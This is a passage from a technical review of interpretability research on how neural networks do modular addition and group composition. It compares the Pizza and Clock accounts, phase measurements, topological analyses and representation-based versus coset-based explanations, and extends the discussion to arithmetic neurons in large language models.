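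Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza network, the correct logit depends only on a − b, so the score is 0. Real Pizza networks usually score below 0.4 and Clock networks above it.

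They also tested the networks with an intervention called circle isolation, which keeps only selected pairs of principal components of the embedding, each pair forming one circle. Their two example networks differed on every test:

| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

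With a single circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, while the learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the isolated constant-attention logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues blended constant and learned attention in varying proportions and found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as the learned share increased. Their main plots include only networks with clean circular embeddings, about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained.

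### Measuring phases by their peaks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose a statistic called the phase alignment distribution. To compute it, they train a network from random starting weights, pick one of its neurons at random and record the input pair (a, b) that activates it most. Repeating this for many networks gives a distribution over the n² possible pairs. A simple neuron responds most strongly where both of its waves peak, so the recorded pair reveals both phases. If the phases are equal, the pair lies on the line a = b.

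They also measure each pair's distance from this line in steps. For n = 59 the distance is at most 29, and it would average 14.7 if the phases were independent. The distance reflects the phases only if the steps are counted in the relabelled order. With frequency 14, for example, a neuron that peaks at (20, 58) has phases only 6 degrees apart, because 20 and 58 are neighbours in that order.

Their second estimator is the activation's centre of mass. It treats positions as angles, so that 58 and 0 are neighbours, and averages them with more weight for stronger activations. The estimate uses every pair, so noise at any one pair affects it less.

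However, the formula printed in their appendix weights each pair by the absolute value of the preactivation, so a wave's trough counts as much as its peak. For a simple neuron without a bias, the two cancel almost completely, leaving no meaningful centre. Weighting by the output after ReLU would avoid this. The error might not be visible in the heatmaps, because any neuron that treats a and b alike has its centre on the line a = b, whatever the shape of its response.

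The peak has a different limitation because a second-order term may not move it. If γ cos(x + y) is added to a simple neuron's cos x + cos y, the peak stays at x = y = 0 for any positive γ, since all three terms are highest there. The estimated phases therefore don't change, even at γ = 1, where the second-order term carries a third of the variance.

A purely second-order neuron, by contrast, responds equally strongly to all 59 pairs with the right sum, so its recorded peak could lie at any distance from the line a = b. A concentration of peaks near that line is therefore evidence against a first layer made up of pure Clock neurons, but it does not rule out mixtures.

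### Results from 703 networks per architecture

The study covers four architectures with one layer of neurons: MLP-Add, MLP-Concat and the two transformers. According to the appendix, it includes 703 networks of each type, or 2,812 in total, although the main text can be read as saying there are 703 across all four types.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare two architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD is based on a similarity score between points, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. If the similarity averages 0.8 within each sample and 0.7 between them, the squared MMD is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.2. Two identical distributions have an MMD of 0.

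The first two columns of results compare the recorded positions, and the last two compare only their distances from the line a = b:

| Architectures compared | Position of peak | Position of centre | Distance of peak | Distance of centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.052 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.303 | 0.773 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.389 | 0.752 |
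| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.632 | 0.702 |
| MLP-Concat and learned attention | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.570 | 0.639 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.951 | 0.915 |

These values come from the appendix. For the positions in the two transformers, a figure caption in the main text gives 0.0237 and 0.0181 instead of 0.0338 and 0.0210. The appendix values are preferable because the appendix describes the calculation, which used 20,000 neurons per architecture and 50,000 random reshufflings to test significance. Both sets of numbers support the same conclusion.

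The two transformers are the most similar pair in every column. Their phase distributions are similar, but the difference between them is statistically significant. The significance may be overstated because neurons from the same network are not independent observations.

The evidence that MLP-Add belongs with the transformers is weaker. Both transformers are closer to MLP-Concat than to MLP-Add when measured by the distance of the centre of mass. One reason is that every neuron in MLP-Add lies exactly on the line, so even a small spread in another architecture stands out. The comparisons also aren't on the same scale, because the rate at which similarity falls with distance is set separately for each pair of architectures.

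MLP-Add lies on the line by construction, as does the version of the constant-attention transformer that Yip and colleagues analysed. The constant-attention networks in the phase study presumably differ in some detail, since some of their neurons peak off the line. The learned-attention transformer's near-equal phases are the most informative result, because its design does not require them.

### What the older measures detect

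Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, using every input pair and, for gradient symmetricity, all 59³ combinations of a, b and c. The MMD between the two transformers was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. Between MLP-Add and MLP-Concat, it was 1.35 and 1.25 respectively.

They conclude that the transformers are very close to each other under all measures. That overstates the similarity in gradient symmetricity, for which their own table lists a very strong difference. But the two groups overlap, and neither measure classifies every network correctly.

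Their better argument is that MLP-Concat has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, the combination expected of Clock, even though it has no attention and cannot multiply its inputs before the first layer. It gets these scores because its neurons have unequal phases. Clock-like scores are therefore not evidence that attention multiplies the inputs.

Zhong and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They use high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock and treat distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of Pizza. The two transformers differ much less in distance irrelevance.

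### Counting holes

For networks with several layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues turn to topology, which studies properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, explains that Betti numbers count a shape's holes by dimension. The first number counts separate pieces, the second counts loops and the third counts enclosed hollow spaces:

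| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollow spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle or ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A trained network gives only a cloud of 3,481 points, one for each input pair, so we have to infer the holes. Persistent homology connects points that are closer than some distance r and gradually increases r. Loops appear as neighbouring points join and disappear as the gaps fill in. A loop that persists over a wide range of r probably reflects the shape of the cloud, while a short-lived one is probably a gap between points.

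They applied this to clusters in networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random seeds for each model. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both transformers mostly gave discs, and MLP-Concat gave tori. In later layers and at the logits, MLP-Add and the transformers gave discs or circles, while MLP-Concat changed directly from tori to circles. The two transformers had nearly identical results, except that discs persisted into later layers less often in the one with learned attention.

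These results are useful because Betti numbers can be computed without assuming the simple-neuron formula. If a first layer received only waves in a + b, it would appear as a clean circle, which is easy to detect.

A mixture is harder to recognise. Preactivations that combine equal-phase plain waves with a smaller second-order wave form a Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half twist. This band has the same Betti numbers as a circle. When a and b are half a cycle apart, the plain waves cancel and only the second-order wave is left, so the hole has a radius of γ, while the outer edge has a radius of about 2. If γ is small, persistent homology can fail to detect the hole and misclassify the band as a disc.

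The method has the same difficulty at the logits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked some of the discs found there by hand, and each was a ring whose hole was too small for the method to detect.

Such a hole can be small. For n = 59, no two numbers are exactly half a cycle apart, so the calculated distance from the centre to the innermost points of an ideal Pizza cluster's logits is 2.7% of the outer radius. The hole is about half as wide as the spacing between neighbouring points on the outer edge.

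The ideal first-layer disc and the ideal logit cloud have almost exactly the same arrangement of points, 30 concentric rings of 59 points each, and differ mainly in which input pairs occupy which positions. Pairs with the same sum lie on both sides of the centre in the first layer, but all on one side at the logits. Persistent homology does not use which input pair each point represents, so it cannot show whether a network has completed the step from the disc to the answer. When it finds a circle at the logits, the trained network's logit cloud must have a wider hole than the ideal Pizza formula predicts.

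Different shapes can also have the same Betti numbers. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) points out that a sphere with two circles attached has the same three Betti numbers as a torus. This matters little for MLP-Concat, because its four nearly equal principal components are independent evidence for a torus.

### The case for a real difference

Circle isolation is the best evidence that the two transformers work differently, because it tests the effect of changing the networks. When only one circle was kept, the constant-attention network failed at certain differences between a and b, but the learned-attention network did not. The phase study does not repeat this experiment, and two networks with the same first-layer disc should both do poorly on pairs half a cycle apart.

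A small second-order term from attention could explain the result. According to a third-party summary of the conference version of the paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, they also compared first-layer preactivations directly with ideal shapes. The comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and overall size:

| Comparison | Constant attention | Learned attention |
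|---|---|---|
| First layer with the Pizza disc | 0.988 | 0.974 |
| First layer with the Clock circle | about 0 | 0.012 |
| Logits with the Clock circle | 0.940 | 0.941 |

So the first layers of both transformers are very close to a disc. But if the score is standard linear CKA, a similarity of 0.012 to the Clock circle corresponds to a second-order wave about 0.15 times as high as each plain wave. That wave would account for only about 1% of the preactivation variance.

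The second-order wave could still matter where Pizza is weakest, which is when a and b are half a cycle apart. If the wave's phase matches the output weights, it contributes about 18% of the cluster's full signal to the correct answer there. The plain waves contribute less than 3% for the pairs closest to half a cycle apart. Circle isolation would not remove the second-order wave, because it has the cluster's own frequency.

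Yip and colleagues found that the constant-attention network instead handles these pairs using weak waves at twice the main frequency. Keeping only one circle removes those waves, so the network fails on exactly the pairs that need them. On this account, both transformers use mainly the same disc but compensate for its weakness in different ways. Removing the second-order terms from the learned-attention network before isolating one circle would test this explanation directly.

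The logit scores support Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. An ideal Pizza network would have a CKA of 0.81 with the Clock circle, and an ideal Clock network would have 1. Both transformers score 0.94, so they are equally close to Clock, and neither exactly matches the ideal network it is named after.

### One algorithm or two

Part of the disagreement is about what defines an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of plain waves that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), so they define Pizza by this pattern in the logits rather than by the circuit that produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify networks mainly by the shape of the first-layer preactivations. A network with a disc in its first layer and logits that do not depend on a − b would be Clock-like by the first standard and Pizza-like by the second.

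Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also argue from their theorem on random phases that Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The theorem cannot establish this, because it assumes simple neurons and so excludes second-order terms. The evidence has to come from the measurements, which make a pure Clock first layer very unlikely but do not rule out a small multiplicative contribution from attention.

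The researchers have changed their position. In their earlier paper, McCracken and colleagues wrote that networks can compute the same features with "very different pizza or clock circuits" under one abstract algorithm. In the workshop summary, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the two mechanisms are not distinct and that both transformers contain both motifs, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and the logits. But any network that solves the task needs logits that depend on a + b, so second-order terms in the logits do not show that it uses the Clock algorithm.

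Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a more formal standard in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks' explanations are equivalent without knowing what they are, they create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether the variants' internal signals are as similar across the two networks as within each one.

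The method was tested on transformers programmed by hand to check whether a list is a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted its entries. The similarity score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method can detect partial similarity.

Their similarity measure scores two networks by how well linear transformations can turn each one's signals into the other's. The two transformers would probably score high on their first layers, since both have discs. MLP-Concat would score lower, because a linear map can flatten its torus into a disc but cannot recover the torus from the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count all four architectures as variations on one solution, because each uses either the torus or a linear projection of it.

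ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues for 2026, but some 2026 papers still use the older view that Clock and Pizza are distinct algorithms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* describes them as separate solutions that different architectures reach. Nguyen's *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites them as evidence that one task can have several algorithms, but also cites the work that unifies them under the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

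## Tests on other tasks and larger models

The idea of "one frequency" does not apply to most other tasks, because their inputs do not lie on a circle. But the tasks most closely related to modular addition have a direct mathematical equivalent of a frequency, and researchers have looked for it in trained networks. The evidence from language models is less directly relevant.

### One representation instead of one frequency

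A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation has an inverse. Modular addition is an example of a cyclic group. Adding 20 and then 30 modulo 59, for instance, has the same effect as adding 50. The three rotations (counting no movement as one) and three reflections that move an equilateral triangle onto itself form another small group. A network trained on this group would receive two of these operations and predict the single operation equivalent to doing both in order. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

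A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that combining two operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For the triangle, the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect points in the plane form one representation. It is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller ones, because no line through the centre stays in place under all six operations. The group has two other irreducible representations, both made of single numbers. One assigns 1 to every operation, and the other, called the sign, assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections.

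The three representations have 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 matrix entries, the same number as a neuron's lookup table for this group. Any table is a sum of one part from each representation. These parts are orthogonal, so the variance share can be computed for representations as it was for frequencies. For example, a table with 3, 0, 0 for the rotations and −1 for each reflection is the sum of the sign and the table 2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, which comes from the 2 × 2 matrices. Each part has half the variance, so this neuron mixes two representations equally.

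Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, conclude that frequencies are best understood as irreducible representations. They propose that networks solve every group task in the same way, by turning a and b into matrices, multiplying them and scoring each answer by how closely its matrix matches the product. For the cyclic group, the matrix for a at frequency f is a rotation by the angle 2πfa/n, and its entries are the cosine and sine of that angle.

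### Networks trained on permutations

Chughtai and colleagues tested this mainly on the 120 permutations of five items, using an MLP with learned embeddings and 128 ReLU neurons. Apart from the constant, this group has six irreducible representations: the sign (1 for an even number of swaps, −1 for an odd number), two with 4 × 4 matrices, two with 5 × 5 and one with 6 × 6. The network used only the sign and one of the 4 × 4 representations, called the standard one. Of its neurons, 7 carried only the sign, 119 carried only the standard representation and 2 were always off.

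The clean division is more informative than the high share of standard neurons. The sign accounted for about 7% of the variance in the embedding matrices and was concentrated in seven neurons. If every neuron had instead mixed the two representations, with the sign making up 7%, each would still have had a variance share of 93%.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, including two cyclic ones, with four random seeds for each combination. In the MLPs, terms from the representations each network used accounted for 86% to 96% of the variance after ReLU. These figures combine all the representations in a network, so they do not show how many representations each neuron carried. The neuron-by-neuron division comes from the one network trained on five items.

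"One representation" is also a weaker condition than "one frequency". A wave of a given frequency has two free numbers, its height and its phase, while a table from the standard representation has 16, because it can be any weighted sum of the entries in a 4 × 4 matrix.

### A theorem for all finite groups

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that for any finite group, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation, plus its complex conjugate if the two differ. The 16 weights of a standard neuron then form a rank-one 4 × 4 matrix, which has seven free parameters.

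Geometrically, a rank-one table describes how far one fixed arrow points along a second fixed arrow after the operation is applied to the first. When the operations are rotations of the plane, this measurement is a cosine wave, and the angle between the arrows sets its phase. Rank-one tables are therefore the natural counterpart of the sinusoids in a simple neuron.

The theorem assumes one-hot inputs, squared preactivations, training on all pairs and weights of fixed length. It also replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate only while the logits are small. Training on the true loss provably stays close to training on this approximation for any fixed period, but the bound on the gap between them grows exponentially with time, and the theorem is about the limit of infinite training time. Memana's single-neuron counterexample does not contradict the theorem, because that neuron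 uses ReLU.

An experiment with a group of 21 operations agreed with the theorem. The 20 strongest neurons each had a single representation, and their grids approached rank one during training. However, the researchers used an unusual procedure in which they first trained the directions of the weights, then froze them and trained only their scale.

The networks in the two studies differed in which representations they learned most often. With one-hot inputs and squared preactivations, neurons trained on the permutations of four items learned larger representations more often. The paper attributes this to the starting weights, since a random table has more variance in representations with more matrix entries. Chughtai and colleagues found nearly the reverse in 50 networks trained on the permutations of five items. The sign and standard representations were the most common, and the 6 × 6 one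 never appeared. These networks used learned embeddings and weight decay, and most used only two representations. Networks with one-hot inputs and networks with embeddings differ in the same way on modular addition.

### The rival account by cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiments on permutations of five and six items with the same architecture, but explained the results differently. In plots of how a and b contributed to each neuron's preactivation, the contributions took only a few distinct values for almost every neuron. Each value corresponded to a coset, such as all the permutations that move item 5 to place 1.

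Their explanation is easiest to follow for one neuron. Suppose permutation b acts first and moves the item in place 5 to place j. Permutation a then moves the item in place k to place 1. The two together move an item from place 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. The neuron's tables depend only on k and j:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of a, if k is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
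| Contribution of b, if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The contributions cancel only when j = k. ReLU removes the negative sums, but a second neuron with all signs reversed recovers them. If the two outputs add up to a positive number, the answer cannot be a permutation that moves 5 to 1, so the output weights can lower the scores of all such permutations. The 25 pairs of starting and final places are enough to identify every permutation.

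Stander and colleagues measure how well a table fits a set of cosets by adding up its variance within each coset and dividing by its total variance. Dividing again by the number of cosets gives the share of variance the cosets leave unexplained. This share is 0 for the neuron above and close to 1 for a random table with large cosets.

Stander and colleagues' description of this neuron agrees with that of Chughtai and colleagues, although Stander and colleagues present their conclusions as completely different. Any table that depends only on k and averages to zero lies entirely in the standard representation and has rank one, with the second arrow pointing in the direction that belongs to place 1. The coset account adds a claim about that direction. A rank-one table with two arbitrary arrows could take 120 different values instead of five.

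The measurements by Chughtai and colleagues allow a check that neither paper makes. They report how the variance of the 119 standard neurons after ReLU divides among functions of a, of b and of the combined permutation ab. The same shares can be calculated for the coset neuron above:

| Part of the output after ReLU | Ideal coset neuron | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard representation of a | 38.8% | 39.6% |
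| Standard representation of b | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| Standard representation of ab | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| Everything else | 10.6% | 12.1% |

A rough calculation for rank-one tables with arbitrary arrows gives only 3% to 4% for ab, so the measured 11.3% supports the coset account of individual neurons. The sign neurons also fit this account. A neuron that subtracts the sign of b from the sign of a is active after ReLU only when a is even and b is odd. Its variance then divides equally among the signs of a, b and ab, and Chughtai and colleagues measured 33.3% for each.

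The two definitions of a single feature can still disagree. For example, a table might depend only on which two items end up in places 1 and 2, in either order. There are ten possible pairs, and each corresponds to a coset. If each pair is given an arbitrary value, the table fits these cosets perfectly but generally mixes the standard representation with a 5 × 5 one. A neuron with this table carries one feature by the coset definition and two by the definition based on representations.

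### Rotations and reflections of a polygon

Dihedral groups generalise the triangle example to a regular polygon with n corners, which has n rotations and n reflections. For most of their representations, a rank-one table is one wave across the rotations and another across the reflections, with the same frequency and height but possibly different phases. This is the closest analogue of the simple neuron outside modular addition.

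McCracken, Wei and colleagues found in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication* that preactivations in MLPs concentrate on exact or approximate cosets. A 2026 paper, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, extends the result to transformers. It groups neurons that activate similarly and finds that each cluster corresponds to a Cayley graph, a diagram whose lines join operations that differ by a fixed step. The number of clusters needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the task, as in modular addition.

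If "approximate coset" means the same here as in the work on modular addition, any single-frequency wave would satisfy the first finding. The finding that the neurons form clusters with a recognisable structure is more specific.

### Modular addition inside a larger task

Models rarely receive only two numbers as input. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a small transformer on sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19", where the model has to look up b before adding modulo 59. The task used 12 variables, and the training data left out about 30% of the number pairs and never showed certain variables in certain positions. The model still answered more than 98% of new problems correctly.

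The transformer has two attention layers and a single MLP of 512 neurons after the second. Attention finds the two numbers, a and b, whether they appear directly or through a variable, and the MLP then adds them. The MLP's input was nearly identical for two sequences with the same underlying numbers, so the same neurons handle both kinds of problem. When Exoo and colleagues gave the MLP the processed embeddings of a and b without the rest of the sequence, it answered 99.94% of all pairs correctly.

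They also compared the preactivations with Gromov's formula. The one neuron they show, number 70, matches it almost perfectly at frequency 11. The network has 512 neurons, and they do not report how many others fit or show results from another training run. Every neuron's variance share would be easy to calculate from the isolated MLP.

Two other results are relevant to the simple-neuron formula. Because the MLP's input is close to the sum of the two processed embeddings, and both numbers go through the same processing, each neuron's two lookup tables should be nearly equal, as in MLP-Add, and its clusters should form discs. Exoo and colleagues could predict the model's answer with a linear classifier from the MLP's output but not from its input. If attention had already produced strong waves in a + b, as in the Clock algorithm, a linear classifier on the input should have found them.

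### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their neurons also respond periodically to numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models on ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its size and its position on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Over 100 numbers, these periods correspond to frequencies of 50, 20, 10 and 1.

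In GPT-J, the researchers selected the 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, with the largest estimated effect on the answers. With all other neurons held at their average output, the model still solved 80% of the problems. They then fitted each selected neuron's preactivation with waves of all four periods in a, in b and in a + b, plus three linear terms. Replacing the real preactivations with the fitted ones kept about 75% of the performance.

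This replacement test does not check whether a neuron has a single frequency. Each fit contains 12 waves, so a neuron that mixed all four periods equally could pass as easily as one with a single period. The fitted heights would show how strongly one period dominates in each neuron, but Kantamneni and Tegmark use them instead to compare the waves in a and b with those in a + b. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 respond mainly to a and b, and those in layers 19 to 27 respond mainly to a + b.

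These neurons receive their input after many earlier layers have processed the text. The closest result to a first-layer measurement is a Fourier transform of GPT-J's internal vectors just after its first layer, which has clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. But the transform is averaged over all the entries of the vectors, so it cannot show whether an individual neuron has one period or several.

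Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found more direct evidence of clusters in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to add numbers and to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. In layer 18, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, that contribute to both tasks. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer's MLP to zero instead reduced it to 86%.

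The 28 neurons fall into separate clusters with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron also writes its output in the directions the model uses for the same period. A model with eight billion parameters thus shows a match between input and output frequencies like the one in modular addition.

However, Feucht and colleagues chose these neurons because their output weights point towards the part of the model's internal vector that holds the sum, so we can't infer from them what share of the layer's neurons have a single period. A neuron with a single period may also combine several sinusoids, as in Swaroop's flattened waves. For example, one neuron in the period-5 cluster has an input signal that is strong at multiples of five, and this signal could also contain a wave of period 2.5.

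The simple-neuron formula also doesn't apply directly to Llama's neurons, which calculate two signals from the input instead of one. Each neuron passes the first signal through a smooth activation function and multiplies the result by the second. When the task involved months, weekdays or hours, one signal depended on the starting point and the other on the number of steps in about 17 of the 28 neurons. Multiplying a wave in *a* by a wave in *b* produces second-order terms directly, whereas a ReLU neuron produces them from a sum. For ordinary addition, both signals depended on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

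The two studies show that sorting neurons by period can be useful well beyond small networks trained on one task. But neither tests the claim about first-layer neurons, because neither examines a first layer that receives the two numbers directly.

### When the features are not known in advance

In modular addition, researchers can list every candidate feature before training. For n = 59, these are the 29 frequencies. Other mathematical groups have a similar list of representations. Chughtai and colleagues call this an advantage of their approach because they can compare what a network learned with a known ground truth. They also note that a "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily in general.

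Any complete set of components can describe any neuron, so whether a neuron looks simple depends on which set a researcher uses. A neuron with one frequency would look complicated if described by its responses to each of the 59 numbers, and a neuron that responded to just one number would have all 29 frequencies. Waves suit modular addition because shifting an input leaves their frequency unchanged, but most inputs to a language or image model have no such symmetry to single out one set of components.

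Llama places the months on a circle but adds them in base 10. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers convert to February. Because months repeat every 12, a researcher might reasonably have looked only for waves of period 12 in layer 18. The researcher would then have missed the periods 2, 5 and 10 and might have concluded that the neurons had no simple structure.

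Alternatively, sparse autoencoders can learn the candidate features from the model's own activations, describing each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. But the researcher has to choose the size of that set and how many directions to use for each activation, and both choices can change how many features a neuron appears to have.

Researchers also can't check a language model's neuron on every possible input, as they can in modular addition. A neuron that has a single period on addition problems might respond to something unrelated in other text. Even within arithmetic, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their description of numbers worked less well than a general-purpose one for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. A count of features per neuron in a language model therefore applies only to the inputs and candidate features that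 the researcher used.
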